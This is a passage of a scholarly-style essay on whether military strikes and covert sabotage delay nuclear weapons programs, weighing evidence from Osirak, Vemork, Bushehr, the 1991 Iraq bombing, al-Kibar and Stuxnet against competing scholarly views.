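The figure matches a rule of thumb for reactors that burn natural uranium, which make about one gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt of heat. By that rule, a 70-megawatt reactor running all year would make 25.5 kilograms. But Osirak's fuel was 93 percent uranium-235, so it contained little of the uranium-238 that turns into plutonium, and Iraq would have had to put extra uranium in or around the core. If Tamsett's figure comes from this rule, it is for a different kind of reactor than Osirak.

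His case could hold even with a much lower figure. Albright and Hamza (1998), in *Iraq's Reconstitution of Its Nuclear Weapons Program*, report that Iraqi teams conservatively expected 5 to 7 kilograms a year, roughly one bomb's worth. Iraq later told inspectors that its scientists had calculated a maximum of 2 kilograms. Khidhir Hamza's reliability is disputed, but Iraq also had a reason to give the inspectors a low number.

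The CIA's *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983) called the raid a significant setback that had eliminated both of Iraq's short-term ways of getting material for a bomb until the reactor was rebuilt. Iraq could have used the reactor to make plutonium or, as is less often discussed in the debate, taken the reactor's fuel. France had shipped only about 12 kilograms of highly enriched uranium before the raid, but two more shipments of that size would have taken the French fuel alone past the IAEA's planning figure for a bomb. In the emergency plan of August 1990, Saddam's scientists meant to combine the French fuel with Soviet-supplied uranium, which they first had to enrich further. If Osirak had run on highly enriched French fuel through the 1980s, they might have had enough uranium without that step, although they would have had to extract it from used fuel. Reiter would answer that France meant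 to switch to Caramel, its low-enriched fuel.

The raid may also have kept Iraq from getting a larger reactor. Shortly before it, Iraqi officials had met an Italian contractor, SNIA-Techint, to discuss a power plant called CIRENE that would burn natural uranium. The CIA thought the plant could give Iraq significant quantities of plutonium after nine or ten years. A partly censored passage in the CIA's *Iraq's Nuclear Program* (1985) refers to unwillingness to resume the talks "for fear of Israeli reprisals". This is some direct evidence, not discussed by Reiter, that the bombing deterred suppliers. But the CIRENE design existed only as an unfinished prototype, and by the CIA's estimate its plutonium would have come too late for the Gulf War.

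### Why France did not rebuild the reactor

The reactor could be repaired. The bombs destroyed the containment vessel and control room but did little or no damage to many of the underground parts. The CIA estimated in *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* that France would need one to three years to rebuild it. A quick repair would have limited the delay to about that long, so the defenders' case depends heavily on what France did next.

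France never quite refused to rebuild the reactor. In July 1983, French officials told American diplomats that a rebuilt reactor would get only low-enriched fuel, in deliveries timed to make secret plutonium production harder, and that France would take back the used fuel. French companies were apparently doing limited work at the site while the two governments negotiated. According to the CIA, France and Iraq still had no agreement in early 1985. Albright and Hamza say Iraq had realized by then that it could not buy a replacement.

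The CIA observed that France had progressively tightened its conditions since the raid. That timing supports Tamsett, but France also had a new president, and Iraq had less to offer the French because the war with Iran had cut its oil exports from more than 3 million barrels a day in 1979 to about 900,000.

France's behavior before 1981 is ambiguous. In 1978 it rejected an Israeli appeal to supply Caramel instead of highly enriched fuel, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. According to Hamza's account on exportcontrols.info, France offered in 1980 to let Iraq help develop a French enrichment process if Iraq would accept Caramel, but Iraq declined. France seems to have wanted the change by then, but it insisted on it only after the raid.

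Some defenders of the raid say France would have kept supplying highly enriched fuel for the money. Reiter replies that if France had cared mainly about money, it would also have rebuilt the reactor, since Saudi Arabia had offered to help pay. But this assumes that the raid did not change French priorities, which is the point in dispute.

Tamsett also argues that the raid drew attention to Iraq and made other sensitive purchases harder. Reiter finds this puzzling, because the bombing revealed nothing new about Iraq's intentions. One possible explanation is that Saddam publicly asked other countries after the raid to help the Arabs get nuclear weapons. In *The Iraqi Nuclear Program*, the CIA thought this had made his Western suppliers more aware of what they risked by selling to him.

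### Whether Iraq could have built a secret reactor

Albright (1997), *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons*, reports that Iraq spent more than $1 billion on at least five methods of enriching uranium, and that the CIA believed in 1993 that the country still had more than 7,000 nuclear scientists and technicians. Tamsett argues that without the raid Iraq might have put such resources into secret plutonium reactors.

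Between 1985 and about 1988, Iraq planned Project 182, a 40-megawatt reactor modeled on Canada's NRX, with natural uranium as fuel and heavy water to slow the neutrons. The rule of one gram of plutonium per megawatt-day applies to this type of reactor, so running it 250 days a year would have made about 10 kilograms of plutonium annually, with no inspectors present. Iraq abandoned the project at least partly because its electromagnetic enrichment program needed the same resources.

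Reiter gives several reasons to doubt that the secret reactor would have been ready by 1991 without the raid. With Osirak intact, Iraq would probably have taken some years to discover that inspectors were an obstacle and turn to a secret reactor. When the project ended, the scientists working on heavy water had done little more than read the technical literature and take preliminary measurements. They had also planned to use parts from the ruins of Osirak, which would not have existed without the raid.

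Albright and Hamza dispute the starting date. They say Iraq had drawn up plans for a heavy-water reactor and bought some minor items for it before the bombing, then returned to the idea when it could not replace Osirak. Reiter notes that Hamza's claim contradicts what Iraqi officials told the inspectors. Even if Hamza is right, Iraq would have had to move much faster than it did between 1985 and 1988. This is the least convincing part of Tamsett's case.

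### Whether enriching uranium was harder

Tamsett's claim that enrichment went badly is better supported. Iraq's main electromagnetic plant, at Tarmiya, had eight large separators working by late 1990. In their best month they produced about 150 grams of uranium at 4 percent enrichment. Albright calculates that this was about 5 percent of what their designers intended. In total, the electromagnetic program produced about 1,300 grams of low-enriched uranium and almost nothing more highly enriched. It once enriched uranium past 40 percent, but only 0.06 grams of it, and Hamza called this a trick to quiet the program's critics.

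Tamsett thinks Iraq could not have overcome these problems, but Reiter thinks Tamsett underestimates how far Iraq had come, especially with centrifuges. Albright also believed that Iraq could have fixed the electromagnetic machines with enough time and money. He doubted that the machines could have produced enough enriched uranium for a bomb before 1992, or before mid-1993 without a supply of partly enriched uranium, and he expected it to take at least a year or two longer.

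Tamsett supports his view by citing the CIA's 1983 judgment that an Iraqi weapon "depends critically on the foreign supply of a nuclear reactor". Reiter points out that the CIA was discussing plutonium. The agency was also unaware of the enrichment program. In the same assessment, it said it saw no identifiable nuclear weapons program in Iraq, nearly two years after Iraq had begun one.

The record of foreign sales also gives Tamsett little support. Besides the German centrifuges and the Yugoslav plant, Iraq obtained a German flash X-ray machine, which can photograph the inside of an explosion. In August 1988, German centrifuge experts took secret drawings to Baghdad, and Albright counts about 160 classified technical reports that Iraq received from such experts. When Washington blocked an American company's sale of computerized reactor controls, Iraq ordered them from the company's Swiss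 subsidiary, according to the CIA. Western governments eventually became more careful. In 1990, nine years after the raid, a German firm canceled a second round of training courses for Iraqis because the West German government had become suspicious.

Tamsett also thinks that hiding the program at several sites made it harder for scientists and engineers to work together. Reiter objects that Tamsett offers no examples and that Saddam's government had already kept its scientists apart before 1981. He mentions a 1984 conference where Iraqi nuclear physicists heard about progress on one of the enrichment methods.

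These failures show that enrichment was slow, but the raid delayed Iraq only if the plutonium route would have been faster, which would have required getting past the inspectors. Enrichment could also have eventually supplied a larger arsenal. Hamza said that when the Gulf War stopped the program, it was on course to make six weapons a year. Without the war, the raid might have delayed Iraq's first bomb but still left it with more bombs by 2000.

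### Whether Iraq could have built the bomb itself

Tamsett treats Iraq's lack of a bomb in 1991 as proof that the raid succeeded. Reiter answers that unsolved design problems would have kept Iraq from building a working weapon until some years after the war, whichever material it used.

The inspectors were less confident of this. They concluded that Iraq's emergency program could have finished a design for an explosive device by the middle or end of 1991 if it overcame certain technical problems. Albright and Hamza thought that in January 1991 Iraq was between a few months and a year from building one. But Iraq was much closer to a crude device than to a weapon it could fire at Israel, because the device would have been about 120 centimeters across and Iraq's Al Hussein missile could carry a warhead only 70 to 80 centimeters across.

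Reiter also assumes that the design work would have gone at the same pace without the raid. Iraq told inspectors that it formally decided to build weapons in 1988, when it expected to have its own enriched uranium within a few years, and that it aimed to have its first weapon by the summer of 1991. This suggests that the designers' schedule depended on when the uranium would be ready. If plutonium had been accumulating from 1982, Saddam would have had a reason to start them earlier. Albright and Hamza date the start of work on the explosive to the mid-1980s, so it took about six years to near completion. The same work begun in 1982 might have reached that point by 1988, though Iraq would have had to do it without some of the foreign equipment it bought later.

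Reiter is still right that Iraq's failure to build a bomb by 1991 doesn't prove the raid worked, since Iraq might have failed anyway. But this doesn't show that Iraq would have failed if it had been making plutonium for nine years.

### What Iraq would have had by 1991 without the raid

The two sides disagree mainly about whether inspectors and French technicians would have stopped Iraq from misusing Osirak, and whether Saddam would have started a secret program elsewhere if Israel had not bombed the reactor. The table gives the probable result for each combination of answers. It assumes that the reactor starts in 1982 and makes 1 to 8 kilograms of plutonium a year if Iraq cheats, and that a bomb takes 8 kilograms.

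| | No secret program elsewhere | Secret program anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections work | No bomb and no plutonium for one. Iraq has a working reactor and a stock of French fuel. | No bomb. Iraq has the reactor, the fuel and an enrichment program no further along than the real one. |
| Inspections fail | Plutonium for one to nine bombs if Iraq cheats from the start, or for two at most if it waits until the French technicians leave in 1989. A bomb is possible if Iraq also works on the design. | The same plutonium, with a hidden organization that can turn it into a weapon. This is the likeliest case for a bomb by 1991. |

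The raid could have kept Iraq from getting a bomb before the Gulf War only in the bottom row's cases. In the top left, it provoked a weapons program that would not otherwise have existed, as Braut-Hegghammer believes. In the top right, it destroyed a reactor that was not producing plutonium and perhaps made Saddam start the secret program somewhat earlier, which is close to Reiter's view. Tamsett's argument holds only in the bottom row, unless Iraq could have built a secret reactor in time.

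There is some evidence that inspections could have failed. Albright and Hamza say that Iraq planned to remove its undeclared uranium from the reactor before each visit and to defeat the cameras. Iraq later cheated at its Soviet-supplied reactor, which was also under safeguards. It made uranium targets in its Italian-built fuel plant, irradiated them in the reactor, and extracted a minute amount of plutonium. The Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* reports that inspectors found out only after the Gulf War. David Kay, who led the early postwar inspections, thought Baghdad had cleverly manipulated the IAEA, according to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*.

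But French technicians would have been at Osirak every day until 1989, and France controlled the fuel. Hamza conceded in 2003 that "it was difficult to cheat using that reactor." Iraq made a few grams of plutonium unnoticed at another reactor, but that is poor evidence that it could have made several kilograms at Osirak with foreigners in the building. Iraq therefore seems unlikely to have succeeded before 1989, and after that it would have had less than two years.

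But inspections can only detect cheating, and in August 1990 Saddam stopped caring whether he was caught. He was already under an embargo, so a French threat to stop supplying fuel would not have deterred him. Even in the top row of the table, he could have seized whatever fuel was in the country. How quickly his scientists could have made a bomb from it depends partly on how much highly enriched uranium France had delivered by then.

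The evidence on whether the raid led to Iraq's secret enrichment program is more evenly balanced. Iraqi scientists had begun work related to electromagnetic separation in the 1970s and were evaluating enrichment methods before the raid. Yet Albright reports that Jafar Dhia Jafar, who ran the program, told inspectors it could not have gone ahead without the Israeli attack. Jafar may have meant that the raid persuaded Saddam to pay for it. His statement is the strongest evidence that the raid led to the program, although he had an obvious interest in blaming Israel for a program that broke Iraq's treaty commitments.

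Robert Farley, in The National Interest's *In 1981, Israel's Deadly Air Force Took out Saddam Hussein's Only Nuclear Reactor*, says that most analysts doubt Iraq would have had a weapon by 1991 with Osirak intact, but that nobody can know. Iraqi records could narrow the uncertainty. In 1995 Iraq gave the IAEA more than 500,000 pages it had been hiding. A purchase order for heavy-water equipment from before June 1981, or an enrichment budget from that spring, would suggest that Saddam was going to start a secret program anyway. The original calculations of Osirak's output would show whether his scientists expected 2 kilograms a year or 7, and any surviving plan for defeating the cameras would show how serious they were about doing it. The French archives might show whether France would have kept sending highly enriched fuel.

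## The view that the effect depends on how advanced the program is

The debate over Osirak concerns a single raid, and neither side's conclusion necessarily applies to other strikes. Some researchers think the effect of a preventive strike depends largely on how advanced the program is when the attack comes. On this view, a raid that would end a young program could push an advanced one to produce a bomb sooner.

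Much of the evidence comes from *Attacking the Atom* (2011), in which the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann examined 16 attacks on nuclear programs between 1942 and 2007. They found that peacetime attacks had delayed programs modestly and that wartime attacks had often caused little or no delay. That year, Braut-Hegghammer, the historian of Iraq's program, published a hypothesis about which programs an attack would slow and which it would speed up.

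### How Kreps and Fuhrmann judged the attacks

They counted any use of force by a state against facilities related to a nuclear weapons program if the attacker meant to delay the development of a bomb.

| Target | Attacker | Years | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy water from Norway, for Germany | The Allies | 1942–1944 | 4 |
| Osirak, Iraq | Iran | 1980 | 1 |
| Osirak, Iraq | Israel | 1981 | 1 |
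| Bushehr, Iran | Iraq | 1984–1988 | 7 |
| Iraq's nuclear sites | The US-led coalition, then the US | 1991, 1993 | 2 |
| Al-Kibar, Syria | Israel | 2007 | 1 |

These 16 cases are far from independent, because they involve only four countries' programs and seven are raids on the same unfinished power plant at Bushehr. Those seven may not fit the definition. Fuhrmann says elsewhere that Iraq bombed Bushehr as part of a broader campaign against economic and industrial targets, and David Rodman, writing in The Times of Israel, thinks Iraqi pilots may just have seen a promising target.

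Kreps and Fuhrmann judged delay by looking at what they call chokepoints, the enrichment plants, reprocessing plants and reactors a state needs to make fissile material. They judged the delay to be longer when a state lost more of its chokepoints and had fewer left. They thought that destroying all of a state's chokepoints when they were nearly complete could set the program back five to ten years. That is less time than most states need to build such plants initially, because a second plant is faster to build. India took more than a decade to build its first enrichment plant and five years to build its second.

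The estimate assumes that the target goes on pursuing the bomb "at a rate similar to what it did prior to the attack", so it is closer to reconstitution time than to counterfactual delay. In the simple model introduced earlier, this assumption means that m, the change in the state's effort, equals 1. Critics of the Osirak raid base their whole case on m being greater than 1.

Kreps and Fuhrmann also looked for three indirect ways an attack might slow a program. First, the target might switch to a method that is easier to hide but harder to master. Rebuilding a reactor might take less than three years, whereas a first centrifuge plant takes 14 years on average, and only seven of the 18 countries that tried centrifuges succeeded. Second, foreign suppliers might pull out, either because their engineers could die in another raid or because the attack had drawn attention to what the buyer was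 doing. Third, inspectors might get more access.

They looked for these indirect effects only in the peacetime cases, because in a war nobody can separate the effect of a raid from the effect of the war. This precaution is sensible, but it biases the comparison, because a peacetime raid could be credited with four kinds of effect and a wartime raid with only one. The wartime raids would therefore have looked somewhat weaker even if they had done just as much.

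### The paradox of attacking early

The finding about peacetime attacks rests on two cases, Israel's raids on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. Each destroyed a single reactor that had never run, in a country that could not yet make fissile material. Kreps and Fuhrmann think both raids delayed the programs, but only modestly, because neither country was close to a bomb. They accept that Saddam Hussein responded by giving Iraq's program more money and staff, but they believe the difficulty of enriching uranium outweighed the increase.

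They describe the pattern as a paradox. An attack works best well before the threat is imminent, when its targets are all in one place. But an attack is easiest to excuse under international law when the threat is imminent. By the time a government can show that its rival is about to build a bomb, the rival has probably spread its plants around the country and trained people who can rebuild them.

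Under the model, late attacks should do better than early ones if both destroy the same amount of work. Suppose a strike destroys five years' worth. A state that was ten years from a weapon can cancel the delay by working 1.5 times as fast, but a state that was two years away would have to work 3.5 times as fast. Early attacks have the advantage only if a mature program loses less. An advanced state with spare centrifuges and experienced engineers might lose just one year's work, in which case it too would need to work only 1.5 times as fast. If neither state then changed its pace, the strike would delay the early program by five years and the advanced one by one.

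An early attack may be hard to justify in law and still have few consequences for the attacker. When the Israeli prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked George W. Bush to bomb the Syrian reactor, Bush refused, partly because he expected "severe blowback" from attacking a sovereign country without warning. Israel then bombed it, and according to Fuhrmann few leaders condemned the attack. Neither government was eager to discuss the raid. Israel kept quiet about it for weeks, and Syria would have had to explain why it had a secret reactor.

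A more serious problem is that many young programs never produce a weapon. Kreps and Fuhrmann count 22 countries that had nuclear weapons programs between 1942 and 2011, only ten of which built a bomb. An early attack will therefore sometimes hit a program that would never have produced one. *Preventive War and Its Alternatives* (Reiter 2006) concludes that preventive attacks are generally ineffective and gives this as one of two main reasons. The other is that targets learn to expect them. Reiter agrees with the 2011 study on most of the facts, but he does not count it as a success when an attack destroys a facility that would not have led to a bomb.

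### Braut-Hegghammer's hypothesis

In her Belfer Center policy brief, Braut-Hegghammer sorts targets by how much of the nuclear fuel cycle they have mastered. The cycle runs from mining uranium to making reactor fuel and handling it after use. A state that has mastered all of it can make fissile material without outside help.

A state with only a few facilities may decide after an attack that rebuilding costs too much, and it may struggle to find a supplier willing to try again. She expects such an attack to reduce the risk that the state gets a bomb.

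She expects mixed results for a state partway to completing the fuel cycle. The attack makes a weapon more expensive, but it also gives the leaders a reason to want one, since a bomb might deter the next attack. Fear of another attack could also discourage them from building one.

A state that has mastered the fuel cycle can rebuild fastest and has the most reason to. It has already spent heavily on the program, and powerful people have careers and budgets tied to it. If its leaders have been divided over whether to build a weapon, an attack may persuade them to build one. She gave Iran as the example and warned that an attack could lead it to acquire a bomb sooner.

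She compares the range of outcomes to a bell curve, which is confusing because the risk she describes rises from one end to the other and doesn't peak in the middle. The hypothesis is also hard to test without agreement on where one stage ends and the next begins. Iraq in 1981 had an unfinished foreign reactor and some shielded rooms for handling fuel. If that counts as a program just begun, her account of Iraq contradicts the hypothesis, since she believes the raid made Saddam far more determined. If the program was already in the middle stage, the case fits, since she described the raid's effects as mixed. Because the best-known case can be read either way, the hypothesis needs other evidence.

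Kreps and Fuhrmann also applied their findings to Iran in 2011 and reached a different answer. They doubted that any of the indirect effects would work, because Iran no longer depended on foreign suppliers and already used centrifuges, which are easy to hide. That left only the delay from physical destruction. Using India's second enrichment plant as a guide, they estimated that a successful strike would set Iran back about five years at best. They assumed that Iran would then carry on at its old pace, whereas Braut-Hegghammer thought the pace would change.

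None of the 16 attacks hit a state that had mastered the fuel cycle, though Iraq was getting close by 1991. The most alarming part of her hypothesis was therefore untested until Israel and the United States attacked Iran in 2025.

### Vemork

In 1939 German scientists chose heavy water to slow the neutrons in their planned reactors. Their program depended on one factory more completely than most nuclear programs have, because its only source of heavy water was the Norsk Hydro plant at Vemork in Norway, which Germany later occupied.

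The Allies still needed four attempts. In autumn 1942, 34 British saboteurs set out in two gliders, but both crashed, and the Germans responded by mining the approaches to the plant. In February 1943 Norwegian soldiers reached it on skis, wrecked 18 of the cells that produced the heavy water, and flushed away 500 kilograms of it, stopping the plant for about two months. That November some 200 American bombers dropped more than 700 bombs, of which 12 did real damage, and production stopped for several more months. When the Germans tried to move their operation out of Norway in 1944, a Norwegian saboteur sank the ferry with 607 kilograms of heavy water on board.

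These attacks physically damaged the program, even though the Germans rebuilt the plant faster than the Allies had expected. But they probably didn't delay a German bomb. Reiter argues that scientific and other errors would have kept Germany from coming close to one before the war ended. If that's right, the Allies couldn't have delayed a bomb by destroying more heavy water.

The case also gives the hypothesis little support. Germany's program was at an early stage, yet the Germans kept going after each of the first three attacks, and when they gave up the site, they continued elsewhere.

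### Osirak in 1980 and Bushehr

Iran bombed Osirak in September 1980, days after Iraq invaded and eight months before Israel's strike. Iranian F-4s hit the site on their way home from another mission and caused only minor damage. Rodman says the raid didn't set Iraq's program back at all. The war probably hurt the program more than the bombs did. Ramberg, in his article for the Arms Control Association, says the fighting drained resources from an effort that was already dysfunctional.

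Iraq then attacked Iran's nuclear power plant at Bushehr. The West German company Kraftwerk Union had begun building two reactors there in 1974, and by the first raid in March 1984 one was 90 percent complete and the other 50 percent. The early raids did little damage. In November 1987 Iraqi aircraft damaged the plant heavily, and a German witness said they had destroyed the core area of both units. The IAEA thought the damage was considerable but far from total. Kreps and Fuhrmann conclude that Iran would have had to rebuild almost from scratch, and that Iraq had needed years of repeated attacks to do this much damage.

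Bushehr is weak evidence of how strikes affect weapons programs. Iran had abandoned construction before Iraq began bombing the plant. After the war Russia took over and promised to finish the first reactor by 1999 but missed that date. The Washington Institute blamed technical and financial problems, though the bomb damage probably made the work harder too. The plant was meant to generate electricity, and its loss did not block the route Iran later took toward a weapon.

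Kreps and Fuhrmann date the start of Iran's centrifuge program to 1987, the year of the worst raids. Because they judged wartime attacks only by what the bombs destroyed, they would have missed any connection between the two. The timing alone proves little, since Iran had been at war for seven years and had other reasons to want a bomb. But if Iraq's attacks helped persuade Iran to start enriching uranium, then the raids that Kreps and Fuhrmann count as a partial success did Iraq more harm than good.

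### The bombing of Iraq in 1991

In 1991 Iraq had the most advanced program that anyone had yet attacked. The attackers had overwhelming air power but did not know where many of the nuclear sites were. On January 16, the eve of the air war, the coalition's target list contained two nuclear sites, according to the Federation of American Scientists. UN inspectors later found more than 20, and classed 16 of them as main facilities. Kreps and Fuhrmann cite a smaller gap from the US Air Force's official survey of the war, which found that Iraq had three times as many nuclear facilities as planners had believed. Both accounts could be correct if planners added targets during the war.

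The bombers devastated much of the research center at Tuwaitha and largely destroyed the electromagnetic enrichment plants at Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat. They hit Ash Sharqat partly by luck, because American intelligence thought it was a rocket factory. They never attacked the centrifuge site at Rashdiya, which they didn't know about, or a plant at Furat that was reportedly making centrifuges. The Pentagon's spokesman told reporters that analysts had thought the Furat plant was "a general industrial facility", according to the Los Angeles Times (1991).

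Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office, found that the bombing had "hit only a tiny fraction of the nuclear targets". Reiter blames the 1981 raid on Osirak, after which Saddam hid and dispersed the program. If he is right, the two attacks shouldn't count as separate tests, because the successful 1981 raid helped cause the later bombing to fail.

Inspections did more than the bombing to end Iraq's nuclear program after 1991. Iraq had lost a war and had to admit inspectors, who uncovered the sites that the pilots had missed. The inspections also make it hard to assess the American cruise missile attack of January 1993, which destroyed machine tools at a complex that had made parts for the electromagnetic program. Kreps and Fuhrmann call that attack an operational success, but Reiter says the program it hit was already dormant.

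### Al-Kibar

Syria provides the best evidence that a strike can end a young program. In September 2007 Israeli jets destroyed a reactor at al-Kibar, in the eastern province of Deir al-Zor, which Syria had been building in secret with North Korean help. The reactor closely resembled the North Korean one at Yongbyon and could have made about one bomb's worth of plutonium a year. The Syrians bulldozed the ruins and did not rebuild.

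Kreps and Fuhrmann estimated that Israel had wiped out about six years of Syria's progress, the average time states have taken to build a reactor of this type. By their own reasoning about second plants, Syria should have been able to build a replacement in less time. They also thought Syria was some way from having a weapon in 2007, because nobody had located a reprocessing plant or any fuel for the reactor.

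Inspectors have since found the fuel. After rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in late 2024, the new government began cooperating with the IAEA and reported a site that Assad's government had never disclosed. The inspectors found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, including 55 tonnes of fuel rods, according to Al-Monitor (2026). Murphy (2026) reported for Reuters that the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said the nearly finished reactor was of a type that could quickly produce material for weapons. If the rods already existed in 2007, Syria was closer to starting the reactor than Kreps and Fuhrmann believed, and Israel may have gained more time than they thought. Syria would still have needed a way to separate the plutonium.

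The same discovery weakens another of the study's conclusions. The study credited the raid with bringing in inspectors, who visited al-Kibar in June 2008, found traces of undeclared uranium, and kept Syria on the IAEA's agenda. Yet inspectors did not find 55 tonnes of reactor fuel in the 18 years after the raid, and it took a change of government to reveal it. Inspections therefore probably constrained Syria less than the study suggested.

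Syria could not have built another reactor by itself, and Kreps and Fuhrmann saw no sign that North Korea had agreed to replace the first. This fits what Braut-Hegghammer expects of a beginner. Al-Monitor's *UN watchdog formally ends probe into Assad-era nuclear sites* (2026) reports that in August 2026 inspectors found no nuclear material or equipment at two other locations they visited, and that the IAEA's board closed its investigation the following month. A secret revival of Syria's program, like the one in Iraq, now looks very unlikely.

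But Iraq in 1981 was at about the same stage as Syria in 2007. Each had one unfinished reactor, a foreign supplier and no way yet to make fissile material, though Syria's reactor was much better suited to producing plutonium. Saddam responded with a secret program that cost more than a billion dollars, while Assad apparently gave up. The stage of the program can't explain that difference. Iraq had oil money and trained physicists, and it could still buy equipment in Europe. The resources a state has after an attack may matter as much as how far its program had advanced.

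### What the historical record can't show

The contrast between peacetime and wartime attacks depends on just two peacetime cases. If such raids worked only half the time, two successes in a row would happen one time in four. Israel also carried out both raids, and each targeted a single above-ground reactor that had not started up. Any of these shared features could explain the results as well as the absence of war does.

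Attackers also choose their targets, so comparing the programs they attacked with those they left alone can mislead. Fuhrmann lists six countries whose nuclear programs others seriously considered attacking, but didn't attack, before they had a bomb: Israel, China, South Africa, India, Pakistan and North Korea. All six went on to build nuclear weapons, while none of the four countries targeted in the 16 attacks has done so. That comparison alone would make preventive strikes look almost perfectly effective.

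However, the six may have escaped attack for the same reasons they got the bomb. Fuhrmann argues that governments consider whether a raid could succeed, which makes them more likely to strike programs with one main chokepoint, like those in Iraq and Syria. American officials held back from bombing China in the 1960s and North Korea in 1994 partly because they feared the military consequences. A country that can make an attack that dangerous may also be better able to finish a bomb.

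The bias could also run the other way. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, analyzed attacks and near-attacks from 1941 to 2000 and found little sign that fear of retaliation or condemnation deterred attackers. Attackers were influenced more by whether they expected the other state to use its bomb or behave aggressively once it had one. If attackers pick the most threatening states, some of their targets may be unusually determined, and the record would understate how well strikes work against an ordinary program.

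Wars and revolutions also limit how long researchers can observe a program after a strike. Germany surrendered about a year after the ferry sank. Iraq planned to have its emergency bomb material ready for final assembly by April 1991, according to the Middle East Policy Council, but the coalition began bombing in January. Syria slid into civil war in 2011, four years after it lost its reactor. Because none of the targets built a weapon, researchers have to estimate both dates that define counterfactual delay.

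Hidden programs distort the record further. States don't attack programs they haven't noticed, so the sample leaves out the states that were best at hiding. Reiter points out that the Allies knew nothing of Japan's wartime nuclear program, and that in July 1949, a month before the first Soviet test, the CIA didn't expect a Soviet bomb until mid-1951. A target that rebuilds in secret also looks like one that has given up, and Braut-Hegghammer warns that strikes can therefore create a false sense of security, as the Osirak raid did for most of the 1980s. The strike on Syria's reactor seems to have been a real success, but researchers would probably still believe that the reactor had no fuel if Assad had stayed in power.

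## Whether covert sabotage and killing scientists delay a program

States have also tried to stop weapons programs secretly by damaging equipment and killing the people who know how to use it. Covert action might slow a program without provoking the response that critics of the Osirak raid describe. In the model introduced earlier, it would add to the remaining work (D) and reduce efficiency (c) without increasing the target's effort (m).

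Horschig's *A Turn to Nuclear Counterproliferation* lists 70 operations against nuclear programs between 1940 and 2023, including air strikes, cyberattacks and assassinations. Fifteen took place in the early 2020s, more than in all of the 1980s. The list can't provide a success rate because the purpose of some operations, such as the hacking of American weapons laboratories, isn't publicly known. Drawing on other research, Horschig concludes that covert operations carry less risk of escalation than open attacks but rarely stop a program.

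### Iraq before 1981

According to Reiter, Israel filed a false laser patent in the late 1970s to mislead Arab nuclear researchers. In April 1979 its agents set off explosions at La Seyne-sur-Mer, a French port near Toulon, that damaged the two reactor cores meant for Iraq. Repairs delayed the shipment by about six months. Reiter mistakenly places the explosions near Toulouse.

Israeli agents may also have killed an Egyptian engineer in Paris and two Iraqi engineers, all of whom worked for Iraq's program. In 1980 they allegedly bombed the home of an Italian engineer, Mario Fiorelli, and his firm, SNIA-Techint. Georgia Tech's *Nuclear Scientists Have Long Been Targets in Covert Ops* describes this as a warning to Europeans working for Iraq. The warning does not seem to have deterred the firm, which was still discussing a power plant with Iraqi officials shortly before the air raid of June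 1981. The CIA reported a fear of Israeli reprisals only after that raid, so the open attack may have deterred the firm after the covert one had failed to.

Israel still felt it had to bomb the reactor two years after damaging its cores, but the sabotage may have given Israel more time to decide. Begin wanted to attack before startup, and without the six-month delay the reactor might already have been running by June 1981.

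These covert attacks may have changed Saddam's determination. Hamza dates the order to build a weapon to December 1979, eight months after the explosions. Reiter, however, doesn't connect the two events and points to Iran's revolution instead.

### Why a hidden attack might provoke less

A government can't retaliate for an attack it hasn't noticed. Even if it suspects sabotage, it can call an explosion an accident to avoid public pressure to respond, as long as the attacker says nothing. According to Zero Day's *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges*, the attackers used Stuxnet, a computer worm, against Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz instead of bombing it, partly to avoid attribution and escalation.

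By late 2011 Iran had discovered the worm and lost several scientists, but it had not retaliated significantly. RealClearWorld's *The Risks of Covert Warfare Between Israel & Iran* (2011) suggests that Iran may have suspected its enemies of trying to provoke it to create a pretext for a larger attack. If so, fear of open war restrained Iran at least as much as deniability did.

Iran has sometimes retaliated militarily. In March 2022, Horschig reports, it fired ballistic missiles at Israeli targets in Iraq after a secret Israeli air strike on an Iranian drone factory. But a government that doesn't fire missiles might still order more centrifuges, which would affect the date of its first bomb more than a missile attack would.

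### How much Stuxnet slowed enrichment

Most analysts attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel. The worm broke some of Iran's centrifuges by changing how fast they spun, while the operators' instruments showed nothing wrong. It accidentally spread beyond Iran, and security researchers in Belarus discovered it in 2010.

The best evidence of the damage comes from IAEA inspection reports. Iran had 8,692 centrifuges installed at Natanz in November 2009. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) reports that Iran removed and replaced about 1,000 of them around the end of that year. It cites officials close to the IAEA who said that up to 10 percent of these centrifuges could fail in an ordinary year. In a few months, Iran had therefore lost slightly more centrifuges than the most it could expect to lose in an ordinary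 year, and most of them were in one section of the plant.

Albright and his colleagues thought Stuxnet could explain the losses but did not consider this proven. Faulty manufacturing was another possible cause, and USIP's *Iran’s Nuclear Setbacks* adds a third, a shortage of high-quality parts. Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, admitted that hostile software had caused problems for "a limited number of our centrifuges".

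Yet Jones (2011), in *What Cyber Attack?*, calculates that by February 2011 Iran was making about 90 kilograms of 3.5 percent enriched uranium a month, 60 percent more than in 2009. Iran could increase production despite the losses partly because many of its centrifuges had been idle. Even in February 2011, it was using at most 5,184 of about 8,000.

Estimates of how long Stuxnet delayed Iran's program vary widely. Some Obama administration officials believed it had set Iran back 18 months to two years, according to NTI's *Natanz Enrichment Complex*. The security company Kaspersky Lab suggested the delay might have been five years or more. Albright's institute said in an early 2011 update, quoted in flyingpenguin's *Stuxnet Failed to Stop or Delay LEU*, that the worm had delayed the centrifuge program in 2010 and helped slow its expansion, but had not delayed the growth of the uranium stockpile.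 In his review of that year in *David Albright's Blog*, Albright judged that Iran had largely recovered.

The direct loss of output was probably small. At the rate Jones gives, 1,000 centrifuges would have made about 17 kilograms a month. If all the broken machines would otherwise have been running, and Iran took a full year to replace them, it lost about 210 kilograms. The plant could make that much in less than two and a half months.

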